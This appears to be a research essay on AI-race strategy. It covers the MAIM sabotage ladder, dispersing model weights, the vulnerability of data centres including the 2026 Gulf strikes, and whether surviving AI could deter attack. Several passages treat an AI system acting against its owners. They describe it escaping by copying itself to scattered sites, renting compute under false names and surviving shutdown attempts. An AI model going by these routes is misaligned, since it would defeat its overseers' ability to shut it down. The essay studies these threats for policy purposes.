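Tan's equations also leave out retaliation. Suppose that after a safe deployment the loser has a 50% chance of doing 100 units of damage to the winner. In the original example, this raises the prize at which states start racing from 12.5 to 62.5, because only the winner suffers retaliation, whereas both states suffer a catastrophe. Tan's proposed deposit, which a state would forfeit if it deployed AGI without a safety certificate, would work for the same reason. Retaliation would discourage races for smaller prizes, but it would not make the race safe,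 because the prize needed to justify the risk also rises by 50 units and the suicide region stays as wide as before. Tan's claim that no second strike exists is therefore an assumption about how helpless the loser would be, not a result of the mathematics.

### Sabotage before the finish

If the loser could do nothing after the race, it would have a strong reason to act before it ended. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) used this to argue against racing. They assumed, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. Any rival that understood this would see the project as a threat to its existence and might risk a limited war to stop it. A state could avoid provoking such an attack only if its rivals didn't understand the stakes, the project stayed secret, or the rivals thought they could win.

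Three months later, *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) named this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, and proposed building a policy on it. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation. Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. Under MAIM, states would sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance before it succeeded. They would not need to know how the bid would end, because a rival that lost control of its AI would endanger everyone, and one that kept control could dominate everyone else.

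The three authors arrange the means of sabotage as a ladder, so that a state can start low and show that it is willing to go higher:

1. Espionage. Spies read developers' messages and learn what a project is doing. At most AI companies, they would need only an unknown flaw in a phone or in the office messaging software.
2. Covert sabotage. Insiders or hackers corrupt the training data, the model or the software that manages faulty chips. Training runs often go wrong by themselves, which helps to hide the attack.
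3. Open cyberattacks. Hackers delete code or disable the cooling systems or power plants on which a data centre depends.
4. Physical attacks on data centres or their power plants.
5. Wider hostilities, including threats against targets that have nothing to do with AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues think MAIM is already the default, because sabotage is much easier than protection. No one can currently defend a data centre above ground against hypersonic missiles. Building one deep underground would take three to five times as long and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. It would be hard to cool and even harder to enlarge, and rivals could sabotage it during construction. Insiders and hackers could still threaten it after it opened.

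A project must also survive every rival's attempt to stop it. If three rivals each had a 60% chance of stopping a project, and their attempts were independent, the project would have only about a 6% chance of surviving.

Hendrycks and colleagues expect that states will have to work to maintain this standoff. They want states to agree on what each step of the escalation ladder means, build data centres away from cities, and accept inspections that separate dangerous projects from ordinary AI services. AI inspectors might check a rival's code and report only whether it broke the rules. The two sides might eventually install joint off-switches. The authors intend the standoff to last some years, until states can verify a safer arrangement.

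RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* gives some support to the prediction that states will sabotage each other. It models the race as a game between the United States and China. In a single round, each country does best by sabotaging its rival, whatever the rival does, although cooperation would produce the most economic growth. This is less encouraging for MAIM as a policy, because the threat of sabotage is supposed to make actual sabotage rare.

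### What has to survive, and what has to stay vulnerable

Hendrycks and Khoja accept that MAIM, despite its similar name, relies on pre-emption, whereas MAD relies on retaliation. They compare this pre-emption to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme.

| | MAD | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers a response | A nuclear attack | Progress towards AI dominance |
| What the response does | Punishes the attacker | Stops or delays the project |
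| What must survive | Weapons for retaliation | The ability to spy on and sabotage the rival |
| What must stay vulnerable | Cities and industry | AI projects |
| What would undermine it | Finding hidden weapons, or an effective missile defence | Hidden, hardened or scattered AI projects |

A MAIM attack is a kind of disarming strike, aimed at a research project instead of an arsenal. Mazarr therefore writes that MAIM "inverts the true logic" of MAD, which was stable because neither side could launch a successful first strike.

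MAIM does require the saboteur's ability to act to survive, and the leader's progress threatens that ability. Mazarr repeats a point he made with two RAND colleagues in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025): a state that reached superintelligence before its rivals struck could then prevent the strike. The threat of sabotage is strongest while the danger still looks distant and may disappear once everyone can see the danger. A missile submarine, by contrast, remains a threat for as long as it stays hidden.

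The two sides also draw opposite lessons from the Cold War about protecting data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues compare protection to missile defence, which the superpowers limited by treaty to keep each other vulnerable. Mazarr compares it to protecting retaliatory forces, which Schelling thought made both sides safer. Each comparison is partly right, because a data centre that survives an attack can help its owner resist but can also go on training the system that its rivals fear, whereas a surviving submarine can retaliate but cannot conquer the attacker. A rival would have to know what the data centre was doing to tell whether protecting it was defensive.

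### Whether sabotage would deter anyone

*Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), tests the proposal against seven conditions for deterrence. A state must be unable to do the forbidden thing without crossing a red line, and others must be able to monitor that line and explain it clearly. The state making the threat must appear able and willing to carry it out. The threatened harm must outweigh the gain, and the government under threat must care about harms and benefits. MIRI thinks the lack of a workable red line is MAIM's main problem.

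Hendrycks's example of a red line is a fleet of thousands of AIs doing AI research without people. MIRI objects that this is about as late as a rival could react. Automation also increases gradually, so a rival may never be able to tell when the line has been crossed. A model trained to write better software will usually become better at AI research too, and developers can improve it further after training in ways they did not foresee. An outside government would find all this even harder to judge than the developers do. Inspections would help, but Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to agree to them because of the threat of sabotage. MIRI calls this circular, because a state would need the inspections to know when to carry out the threat.

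Hendrycks and Khoja answer that, under most forecasts, automated research would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which leaves time to act. They also argue that deterrence doesn't need a precise line. American generals have suggested that a destructive enough cyberattack on vital infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and no cyberattack has taken down the American power grid. But everyone would notice if the grid went down, whereas a gradual increase in automated research might be visible only to the company doing it. MIRI would instead draw the line much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres. That line would be easier to monitor but would delay some of AI's benefits.

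Critics also doubt that sabotage can do more than delay a project. Developers watch a training run closely and can return to an earlier saved version if something goes wrong. By MIRI's account, even Stuxnet probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. In war games about superintelligence that MIRI describes, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects through espionage, cyberattacks and physical strikes, which slowed both projects but never stopped either. War games are weak evidence, and the author says the sample is small. Wildeford and Delaney add that a state could rebuild its data centres, move its training elsewhere or spread it over many sites. Rehman and colleagues doubt that either country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other without nuclear weapons.

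Mutual delay would not necessarily help the state that is behind. Suppose the leader is 24 months from superintelligence and its rival is 30. If sabotage halves both countries' speed, they need 48 and 60 months, and the leader wins by a year instead of six months. To overtake the leader without being slowed itself, the rival would have to hold the leader to less than 80% of its original speed.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that AI is currently very easy to disrupt. The largest data centres are too big and too hot to hide, security at most AI companies is poor, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. The point about chips is the strongest answer to the critics, since a country cannot quickly rebuild a data centre without new ones. Blocking the supply may also hurt the attacker if both sides depend on the same factories.

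Even effective sabotage might not deter a state from racing. Rehman and colleagues point out that a state loses its AI project whether it gives the project up or has it sabotaged. Suppose a state gains 100 by winning, loses 5 by racing, and gains nothing if it gives up or is sabotaged. Racing is then worthwhile unless sabotage succeeds more than 95% of the time. If the attacker also threatened a punishment that would take away 100, a success rate above 47.5% would be enough to deter. This is why MIRI thinks MAIM would have to rely on attacks beyond AI, which are more likely to lead to war. The example favors MAIM because it assumes that a state that gives up won't then lose to its rival.

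Hendrycks and Khoja say MAIM would be useful even against a state determined to race. The state would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, leaving less for research. In the same example, if the cost of racing rose from 5 to 40, sabotage would have to succeed only 60% of the time. Threats tied to the most dangerous methods might also push the state towards safer ones. If it fortified its project and refused to negotiate, its rivals would at least learn something about its intentions.

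Sabotage could also start a war that neither side wanted. Wildeford and Delaney note that the United States said in 2018 that it might answer a damaging enough cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Chinese leaders might therefore decide that living with American dominance was less dangerous than attacking an American data centre, in which case nuclear deterrence would protect the project that MAIM was supposed to threaten. Rehman and colleagues worry instead that two governments might watch each other so anxiously that one attacks on a misreading, and they foresee a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

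Hendrycks and Khoja respond that the race for superintelligence creates these dangers and that MAIM gives states a way to manage them. Without it, a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer outright war to losing the race. They are right that rivals would be tempted to attack under any policy. But a policy of preparing sabotage and treating it as self-defence could also make governments readier to act on poor evidence.

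The leader could instead try to make its rivals less afraid. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider how the United States might show that it would not use advanced AI to destroy other countries' independence. A rival may doubt that AI can give anyone a decisive strategic advantage, that the United States is about to gain one, or that it would use that advantage to destroy the rival's independence. If the rival gave the first claim a 50% chance of being true, and each later claim a 50% chance given the ones before it, it would put the overall danger at one in eight. Modest reassurance might then be enough to prevent an attack. Patell and Guest admit that reassurance gets much harder if a rival is sure that the United States will win. A government with overwhelming power could break its promises with few consequences, and its successor might not feel bound by them.

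### Nuclear weapons as the second strike

A state that already has a secure nuclear force may not need another kind of retaliation. Goldstein and Salib argue that whether AGI can defeat nuclear deterrence matters more than who builds it first. If it can't, the winner of the race will not "rule the world". Katzke and Futerman make nearly the same point. They argue that a decisive military advantage must include a way to prevent nuclear retaliation, so whoever builds superintelligence does not have that advantage if deterrence still works.

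On this view, the loser in Tan's account would keep some deterrent, since the winner could not invade it without risking cities. Goldstein and Salib note that even a perfect missile defence might not end the danger, because a desperate state could threaten to set off a hidden stockpile on its own territory and damage the whole world's climate. Carrying out that threat would be suicidal, so it would be hard to believe in any crisis short of conquest.

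The main objection, made in *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, is that a nuclear arsenal only gains time for a state that cannot keep up in AI, though protection against conquest would still be very valuable. Another problem for the losing state is that nuclear weapons deter attacks, and finishing an AI project first is not an attack. The race would have been over for years by the time the winner made a demand worth fighting a nuclear war over.

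This protection leaves out most possible rivals. Only nine states have nuclear weapons. Some others rely on an ally's arsenal, which raises Schelling's question of whether the ally would accept its own destruction to defend them. In 2026 Iran had neither nuclear weapons nor an ally's nuclear protection, and could not deter the United States and Israel from bombing it.

Companies have no arsenal either. Their government's weapons might deter a foreign missile strike, but would not protect them from the government itself, a domestic competitor or the theft of a model. Companies may still attract attacks meant for states. Patell and Guest cite evidence that Chinese military researchers treated Google DeepMind's achievements as part of American power.

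An AI system acting against its owners' wishes would be in the weakest position. Goldstein and Salib point out that American nuclear weapons are not connected to networks, so nobody can hack them directly. Such a system could not simply take over an arsenal, and no government would threaten nuclear war to save it. To survive an attempt to shut it down, it would need some other protection.

### Too many copies to destroy

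Dispersing copies of an AI model might provide that protection. A trained model consists mainly of its weights, a file of learned numbers that its owner can easily copy. No one appears to have argued at length that copies could give companies or AI systems a second strike, so the case has to be pieced together from remarks made for other purposes.

One possible argument is that an AI power could have a second strike by spreading out copies of its best models. To disarm it, an attacker would have to destroy every copy, or at least every copy that someone could still run. If 20 independent holders each have a copy, and the attacker has a 95% chance of destroying each one, it has about a 36% chance of destroying them all. With 100 holders, the chance falls to 0.6%. The holders could live in many countries, and the attacker might not know about some of them. Any who survived could restore the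 model, resume work and retaliate. An attacker that understood this would expect retaliation and so might never attack.

Hendrycks and colleagues make parts of this argument as warnings. They warn that an AI could escape control and copy itself into scattered data centres, and that nobody can take back dangerous weights once they become public. Mazarr comes closest to making a full case for states. He wants the United States to hide, disperse and harden its AI infrastructure and add spare capacity, as "an analogue" to the guaranteed retaliation of the Cold War. He also wants it to promise not to attack other countries' projects. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also take the Cold War as their model and want a more resilient AI industry. They say their strategy is not a plan for winning the race.

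Mazarr wants the country as a whole to keep enough means of striking back that no attacker could expect to escape retaliation. He does not claim that surviving AI would do the retaliating. The reconstructed argument is weakest for a company or an AI system without other weapons, because the copies themselves would have to provide the threat. Copying helps mainly with survival, one of Wohlstetter's six hurdles for a retaliating force. The surviving copies still need enough chips, data centres and power to run the model. They then have to decide to retaliate, reach the attacker, get past its defences and do enough damage to matter.

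Independence is also hard to guarantee. If all 100 holders use the same software, one flaw might expose every copy, just as one good sensor network might find every submarine. Truly independent holders, however, may not want to retaliate for anyone. An open-weight model is the hardest kind to destroy, but the attacker can download it too, so its survival would give the victim no advantage.

Copies might even make their owner more willing to attack. A comment on *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* points out that an AI system could restore lost copies of itself from backups after a war. It might therefore accept losing 99% of its own side to destroy the enemy completely, since the remaining 1% could rebuild. This lowers D, the attacker's expected loss, in the threshold formula for a disarming strike. If an attacker has an even chance of disarming its victim, reducing D from 100 to 10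 reduces the prize that would justify attacking by the same amount. The essay's author replies that the same is true of any government that cares little about its people, and that states which value their civilians are much easier to deter. Deterrence based on copies would therefore work best between rivals that also had something to lose that they could not copy.

Dispersal and MAIM cannot both succeed, since dispersal protects the projects that must stay exposed for MAIM to work. A defender of MAIM, commenting on Wildeford and Delaney's essay, agreed that hardening and scattering compute would be attractive ways around the threat of sabotage. The commenter suggested that states might agree to keep their compute concentrated, or threaten to attack a large underground data centre during construction. A state that waited for a crisis to scatter its projects could provoke the attack it hoped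 to survive, much as launchers leaving their garrisons might. Mazarr's promise not to attack is meant to reduce that danger, but it would have to be believable before the dispersal began.

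## What an AI rival would have left after a disarming attack

Scattered copies of a model may survive an attack, but an AI rival also needs chips to run them, electricity for the chips and people who know how to use them. An attacker can target any of these, and some methods need no weapons.

### Ways to disarm an AI rival

Bombing a data centre destroys chips that may take months or years to replace, but the owner still has the model weights if a copy is stored elsewhere. Bombing is also highly visible, so it carries a high risk of war. A cyberattack can stop a data centre without a physical strike, but engineers may undo the damage within days, so it suits an attacker who needs only a short interruption.

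Stealing a model's weights does not disarm the owner, who still has the original. The thief's copy ends the owner's lead, and the thief can study it for weaknesses. Deleting the weights disarms the owner only if the attacker reaches every copy, including any kept offline. A patient attacker might instead alter the weights slightly and wait for the owner to copy the damaged version over its backups.

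Only a government with authority over a company can seize it by law, but that government can take nearly everything at once by ordering the staff to hand over the weights and the buildings, without having to find or break anything. In autumn 2025 the Dutch government used a 1952 law to give itself power over decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in the Netherlands. China responded by restricting exports of the chips that Nexperia finished in China, and the Dutch government suspended its order within two months. A company without a foreign government behind it would have had much less to bargain with.

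An attacker can also cut off supplies. A state that can no longer buy chips keeps the ones it has, so the effect builds slowly. If two rivals start with equal compute and only one keeps doubling its compute every year, that one will have eight times as much after three years. Losing access to rented computers is much faster, because a cloud provider can close an account in minutes. An AI system acting against its owners' wishes would be especially exposed to this, since it would have to rent machines under a false name or break into them.

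Controlling supplies gives a country leverage even without a conflict. According to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), the United Arab Emirates agreed to cut its AI ties with China in return for American technology, including chips from Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips.

### What an AI rival owns

An AI rival can try to protect its assets in the same four ways as a nuclear state.

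| Asset | Hide | Harden | Move | Duplicate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Easy, on a drive | Easy, with encryption and a vault | Minutes to hours over a network | Almost free, but each copy is another one to steal |
| Chips for running models | Possible in small numbers, among ordinary servers | Costly | Days or weeks by lorry | Full price for each spare |
| Training clusters | Very hard at full size | Costly and slow | Impractical | Full price, plus fast links between sites |
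| Power | Hard for large plants and lines | Partly | Small generators only | Backup generators or a second grid connection |
| Chip supply | Stockpiles, but not factories | Hard | Years for a factory | Years for a factory, less for a stockpile |
| Staff | Partly | Guards and shelters | Hours | Years of training |

Weights are the easiest asset to protect from destruction because they are small and easy to copy. The software that runs them and the training data are also small. Fifteen trillion word fragments of training data, at about four bytes each, would take up 60 terabytes, which fits on a handful of drives. Chips are much harder to back up because a spare costs as much as the original, and a rival that keeps spares idle falls behind one that uses them.

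Hendrycks and colleagues expect a state's power to depend on both how capable its AI is and how many chips it has to run it. If a drive holding the model's weights survived the attack, the state would keep that capability but would not recover any chips it had lost.

Staff are easy to move but slow to replace. In June 2025 Israel said it had killed at least 14 Iranian nuclear scientists, so researchers at an AI project that another state feared might also become targets. Written records and shared code would reduce the loss, but people who run large training projects know a great deal that nobody has written down. If AI could do the research, a rival could replace lost researchers by copying the model's weights, as long as the chips to run it survived.

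### One drive and ten data centres

A model's weights consist of learned numbers called parameters. At one byte each, a trillion parameters take up one terabyte, which fits on a single drive. The owner could send a copy abroad in a little over two hours over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. A server with eight chips, each with 200 gigabytes of memory, could load the whole model and have memory left to run it.

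Suppose a developer has ten equal data centres, each with a copy of its model, and an attacker destroys eight. The developer still has the model, unchanged, but only a fifth of its chips, so it can do only a fifth as much work. If the attacker destroyed all ten but missed a drive holding another copy, the developer would still have the model but would have to find somewhere to run it.

How much a developer could do with the remaining fifth of its chips depends on which work it drops. If 60% of its chips served customers before the attack, 30% trained new models and 10% did defence work, it could stop serving customers, continue all the defence work and still have a third as many chips for training as before. A government at war could order this, much as governments have ordered car factories to make tanks. The developer would find this hard to keep up for long, since its customers paid for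 the chips.

A surviving submarine with a fifth of a state's warheads can do its damage in an hour, but an AI rival left with a fifth of its chips needs time to do anything with them. The attacker can use that time to look for the sites it missed.

### Guarding a file that exists in many places

Keeping more copies of an AI's weights makes them harder to delete but easier to steal. Suppose an attacker has an 80% chance of destroying any one copy, a spy has a 5% chance of stealing it, and the outcomes are independent.

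| Copies | Chance that at least one survives | Chance that a spy steals at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 5% |
| 10 | 89% | 40% |
| 20 | 99% | 64% |

Encryption removes much of this conflict, because a thief who takes an encrypted drive without the key cannot read it. The owner then has to protect the key as well, which it can do by splitting the key among five people so that any three can rebuild it. A thief would have to get three of the five to cooperate, and an attacker who wanted to make the backups useless would have to kill or isolate three.

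Encrypting backups does not protect the working copies from theft. Every group of chips that runs the model has the weights in its memory, and a popular model runs on many thousands of chips, most of them serving customers over the internet. Developers can slow a thief by limiting how fast data leaves the building, as Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it had begun to do. At ten megabits a second, sending out a terabyte takes more than nine days. The same limit would delay an owner trying to send its latest model abroad during a crisis, so the owner has to make those backups beforehand.

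RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav, Karpur and colleagues, 2024) lists 38 ways to attack a developer's weights and judges that protecting them from the most capable states would take years of further investment. An attacker may also be an AI system, since OpenAI has reported that its own agents reached its research computers in July 2026.

A state trying to preserve a second strike would care more about its AI models being deleted than stolen. A company trying to stay ahead would have the opposite priority, and many of the precautions that companies now take against theft, such as keeping fewer copies and giving fewer people access to them, make deletion easier.

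### How visible the largest sites are

The largest AI data centres use as much electricity as a city and release it all as heat. The research group Epoch AI tracks the construction of large American sites through satellite images and building permits, and can estimate a site's power from its cooling equipment, which is usually outdoors. A foreign intelligence service can presumably do both more accurately.

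The Emirates' plans show how concentrated these sites can be. In 2025 the government announced a 5-gigawatt campus near Abu Dhabi covering 26 square kilometres, slightly less than the area within which one nuclear warhead disables a missile launcher in the earlier examples. The first phase of the campus is a $30 billion, 1-gigawatt cluster called Stargate UAE.

In April 2026, during its war with the United States and Israel, Iran's armed forces released a video that named Stargate UAE as a possible target and showed its location on a map with the caption "Nothing stays hidden from our sight". The exact site had not been public, but two people familiar with the project confirmed to Reuters that the location was right (report carried by The Straits Times). The site is close to an air base that hosts American troops.

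### Data centres under attack in the Gulf

Before sunrise on 1 March 2026, Iranian drones struck two data centres in the United Arab Emirates that belonged to Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest cloud company. Debris from a nearby strike damaged a third AWS data centre, in Bahrain, the same morning. RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* calls this the first physical attack on public cloud infrastructure.

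Iran's strikes on AWS data centers damaged the buildings and cut their power, and the water used to put out the fires caused more damage, according to AWS's statement in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026). *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE* describes disruptions to banking, payments, ride-sharing and food delivery. The American military ran an unclassified version of Anthropic's model Claude on AWS, but did not disclose whether the attacks affected it.

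Iran struck in Bahrain again at least once. Pattanaik (2026), in *Amazon’s Bahrain cloud centre hit in Iran strike, reports say*, describes a strike reported at the start of April, a day after Iran's Revolutionary Guards threatened American companies. In July the Guards said they had "attacked and destroyed" the site's central infrastructure, but w.media's *Iran targets Amazon Web Services data center in Bahrain* (2026) found no confirmation on AWS's status page.

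Six and a half months after the first strikes, AWS could not restore anything held only in Bahrain or only in one of its three zones in the Emirates, according to Geo News' *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centres* (2026). It was still working on the other two zones. AWS said it was replacing the damaged infrastructure but gave no date for reopening. Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers* reports that it told customers to move elsewhere.

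Most customers had done so long before, by restoring backups or copying data they could still reach. So the attack had the same uneven result as the ten-site example. Only information with a copy abroad survived, and the machines were out of use for more than half a year.

The failure in Bahrain also shows how a backup can fail together with the original. Cloud companies divide each region into zones with separate buildings and power, so that a fire or a power cut in one leaves the others running. If each of three zones had an independent 5% chance of failing, all three would fail at once in about one case in 8,000. But the same drones could reach all the zones in Bahrain, so the risks were not independent. InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026) reports AWS's explanation that the damage spanned several zones and exceeded what its services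 could withstand.

These were ordinary cloud data centres, so they are an imperfect guide to an attack on a major AI project. An AI developer would find it harder to move its work elsewhere, because it would need thousands of specialised chips that were free at the time. Justin Copie, who runs a company that works with AWS, told Haranas that people don't realise how scarce computing capacity is. Amazon also had data centres in the rest of the world, and planned to spend $220 billion in 2026, mostly on new infrastructure. A state whose data centres were all on its own territory would have no such reserve unless an ally lent it computing capacity.

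It is less clear what the attacks achieved militarily. RUSI thinks it highly unlikely that Iran knew whether the American or Israeli armed forces were using the sites it hit. Cloud companies do not publish which customers use which buildings, and they can move work between them. A defender can use this uncertainty as China uses its half-empty silo fields.

### Spreading the work out

The war seems to have led the Emirates to rethink their 5-gigawatt campus. Four of Reuters' sources said that it would now probably become a network of sites across the country, although the first phase would stay where it was. G42, the Emirati company in charge, said that work was going as planned and that it continuously reviewed the project's details. Tom's Hardware notes that OpenAI had still not signed a lease there by September, so the war may have affected demand as well.

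Spreading the chips that run a model across sites is fairly simple, because each group can answer requests on its own. Spreading out training is harder, because the chips work on different pieces of data and have to combine their updates after each step. For a model with a trillion parameters, each site could have to send a terabyte of updates per step, which is 800 gigabits a second if a step takes ten seconds. Large companies with their own optical fibre can manage that. Google trained Gemini Ultra across several data centres in 2023, and in November 2025 Microsoft announced that it had linked sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta to work as one system.

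Training a model across several sites that must work in step does little to help a rival survive. If there are ten sites and each independently has a 95% chance of staying online through a crisis, the chance that all ten do is only about 60%. Losing any one of them stops the job until engineers restart it on the other nine from the last saved copy. The attacker can also interrupt training by cutting the fibre between sites.

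A looser method is better suited to surviving an attack. Each site trains its own copy of the model for hundreds of steps, and the sites then combine their results. *DiLoCo* (Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2023) found that eight groups of chips could match ordinary training while communicating 500 times less. In the example, that would cut each site's traffic to under 2 gigabits a second. If a group disappeared, the project would lose that group's share of the work, but the others could carry on.

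But their models were small. One of the largest public efforts of this kind by late 2024 was INTELLECT-1, a model of 10 billion parameters that the start-up Prime Intellect trained on machines across three continents. It was trained on a trillion word fragments, which took about 6 × 10^22 operations by the usual rule of thumb of six operations per parameter for each fragment. That is less than a thousandth of the 10^26 operations that developers and regulators use as a marker for the largest models. The developers of the strongest models publish little about how they train them, so their methods may be well ahead of the public ones.

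### Underground and in orbit

Companies have already put data centres in disused mines, caves and Cold War bunkers in the United States, China and Europe. Most are used to store data safely, and none is close to the size of the campus near Abu Dhabi. Emirati officials are considering underground halls, and sites inside mountains for the most sensitive data, such as military data. Reuters' sources also described interceptors, jamming equipment, blast-resistant concrete and backup power and cooling, but Reuters could not establish how close the government was to a final plan.

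Putting a data center underground protects its chips better than its power and cooling. A gigawatt of power still has to come in through transmission lines or from a nearby plant, and a gigawatt of heat still has to come out. An attacker who can't reach the underground halls can bomb the substation or the cooling towers. The chips would survive, so the owner might resume work in weeks instead of waiting for new ones. The owner could also keep a small part of the site running on generators with fuel stored inside.

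The American start-up Starcloud launched a satellite carrying an Nvidia H100 data-centre chip in November 2025. A 1-gigawatt data centre in orbit would need a little over three square kilometres of solar panels, at about 300 watts per square metre. Anyone could track panels of that size, and the satellites would be as easy to attack as the orbital interceptors discussed earlier. A rival that wants some computing power to survive a disarming attack would do better with a modest number of chips in a mine than with a giant bunker or satellite.

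### Rebuilding with what is left

A victim that has lost most of its chips may still be able to train new models, because training takes less compute than outsiders had assumed. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models the company had released that year, including some that advanced the state of the art, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), he disclosed this figure, which AI companies usually keep secret, because he thinks that recent progress owes much to better algorithms and that rules based only on the size of a training run will miss capable models.

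A run of 10^26 operations takes about 3.5 million chip-days on chips that can do 10^15 operations a second but run at a third of that speed in practice. A developer with 100,000 such chips would need 35 days. If an attack destroyed 80% of them, the remaining 20,000 would need almost six months. At 1.5 kilowatts each, including cooling, those 20,000 chips would draw 30 megawatts, about 3% of the power planned for the first phase in the Emirates. A site of that size looks much like any other commercial data centre.

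backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, considers the announcement bad news for international agreements that depend on monitoring compute. One commenter there concluded that secret projects are easier than planners had assumed. The same reasoning helps the victim of a disarming attack, which could rebuild in a site that the attacker had no reason to notice.

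The estimate is too hopeful for several reasons. McCandlish spoke of most models, and another commenter, Vladimir Nesov, thinks the strongest ones probably took more. Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, so others might need more compute for the same result. The final run is also only part of the work, because developers run many experiments to decide how to do it. A victim whose researchers and code survived could skip most of those experiments, but one that had lost them would have the chips to repeat Anthropic's training without knowing how. An attacker therefore has a reason to target people and records as well as buildings.

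If the victim's pretrained weights survive on a drive, it may not have to start from nothing. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, describes how pretraining teaches a model to predict text and reinforcement learning then teaches it to solve problems, write code and behave as an assistant. With the pretrained weights, the victim can go straight to reinforcement learning and keep improving the model it already had.

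Whether a six-month delay matters depends on what the attacker does in the meantime. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that the first state to build AGI could fully dominate the others, and point out that if it can't, the losers may catch up. A victim left with a fifth of its chips would catch up slowly, and might never catch up if AI had begun to speed up its own development. McCandlish expects progress to accelerate as AI takes over more of the research on algorithms, even if training runs don't get much larger. That would help the side with more chips left to run AI systems as researchers.

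### Models that nobody can take away

An open-weight model is the most survivable asset, because no attack or court order can eliminate every copy. A state that lost its laboratories, its staff and all its own models could still have an advanced AI system the same day if it had some chips and one surviving drive with the open model's weights.

A rival that lost its weights could download an open-weight model, and the best of these are a few months behind the best closed models on the market. This limits what an attacker can achieve by destroying weights. In the example above, retraining a lost model on 20,000 chips takes almost six months, while downloading one that is a few months behind takes hours, and the victim could then continue training it. The victim would be further behind an attacker that has stronger models it hasn't released.

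The lag also depends on companies continuing to release open models. If they stopped, perhaps because their own government told them to, the existing copies would remain but the lag would grow by a month every month. A victim could also end up relying on a model from the state that had attacked it, with no sure way to check the weights for behaviour the developer had hidden in them.

The attacker can download the same model and run more copies of it if it has more chips. It can also spend months before the attack studying how the model behaves and which inputs fool it. This lets it rehearse against this part of the victim's defences in a way that no state can against another's submarines.

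## What a surviving AI rival could threaten, and whether it would be believed

After a disarming attack, an AI rival might still have its model weights on a drive, some chips in a mine and part of its staff. These would help it rebuild, but they would deter an attacker only if the rival could use them to do serious harm. Retaliation with them has to clear the same six hurdles as nuclear retaliation, including getting past the enemy's defences and doing enough damage.

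A deterrent must meet three more conditions. The enemy must know about the threat in advance, because a weapon it discovers after attacking cannot have deterred it. The enemy must also believe that the victim would carry out the threat. And it must not mistake the weapon for preparation for a first strike, because that could lead it to attack sooner. The table compares five possible threats.

| Threat | Survival and delivery | Harm to the attacker | Can the owner reveal it? | Would the enemy believe it? | Use in a first strike |
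|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack by surviving models | Needs some chips and a network connection | Uncertain, and often repairable | Only in general terms | Probably, if the owner has shown its ability | High, against command networks and AI projects |
| Weapons of mass harm | Easier to hide than missiles | Very large, but hard to confine to the attacker | At the risk of provoking an attack | Doubtful, since the owner's people would suffer too | Possible, if nobody can trace the attack |
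| Withholding supplies | Nothing to deliver | Serious but slow | Yes, the dependence is public | Yes, states have done it | Low for rare earths, higher for chips |
| Publishing the weights | Needs one copy and a connection | Loss of the attacker's lead over others | Yes | More after an attack than before it | None |
| Nuclear weapons (states only) | Good with submarines or mobile launchers | Very large | Yes | Yes for national survival, doubtful for a data centre | Depends on their number and accuracy |

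### Why showing a cyberweapon weakens it

A cyberattack is the obvious retaliation for a rival whose main asset is software. The AI Security Institute found that the newest models can take over a simulated company network without human help, at least when nobody is defending it. A surviving model could attack the enemy's power grid, banks or armed forces. Much of the damage would be temporary, though, because engineers can restore data and restart machines. To match even a small nuclear retaliation, the attack would probably have to keep essential services down for weeks across a whole country.

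A threat deters an enemy only if the enemy knows about it, and this is hard to achieve with cyberattacks. A state can test a missile in full view of its enemies without weakening the threat, because they can do little to protect their cities. A cyberattack relies on a flaw in the enemy's systems, which the enemy can fix once it learns of it. Engineers who learn of one flaw also look for similar ones, so a single disclosure can use up several. If a rival knows of 20 flaws and each disclosure leads the enemy to three more of them, five disclosures use up all 20.

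A rival can reduce this problem by showing what its model can do in general while hiding the particular flaws it would exploit. It might let an outside body test the model on a mock network and publish the score. The enemy would then know that the model was dangerous but not which of its own systems would fail. This keeps the weapon usable but makes the threat less convincing, since a confident government may believe that its networks are better defended than the mock one.

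Cyberattack also does poorly on the requirement that a deterrent not look like preparation for a first strike. To retaliate quickly, a rival may need to break into the enemy's networks in peacetime and stay there. An enemy that found the intruder could not rule out a surprise attack using the same access to disable its command system or AI projects.

### Why an older model loses its force

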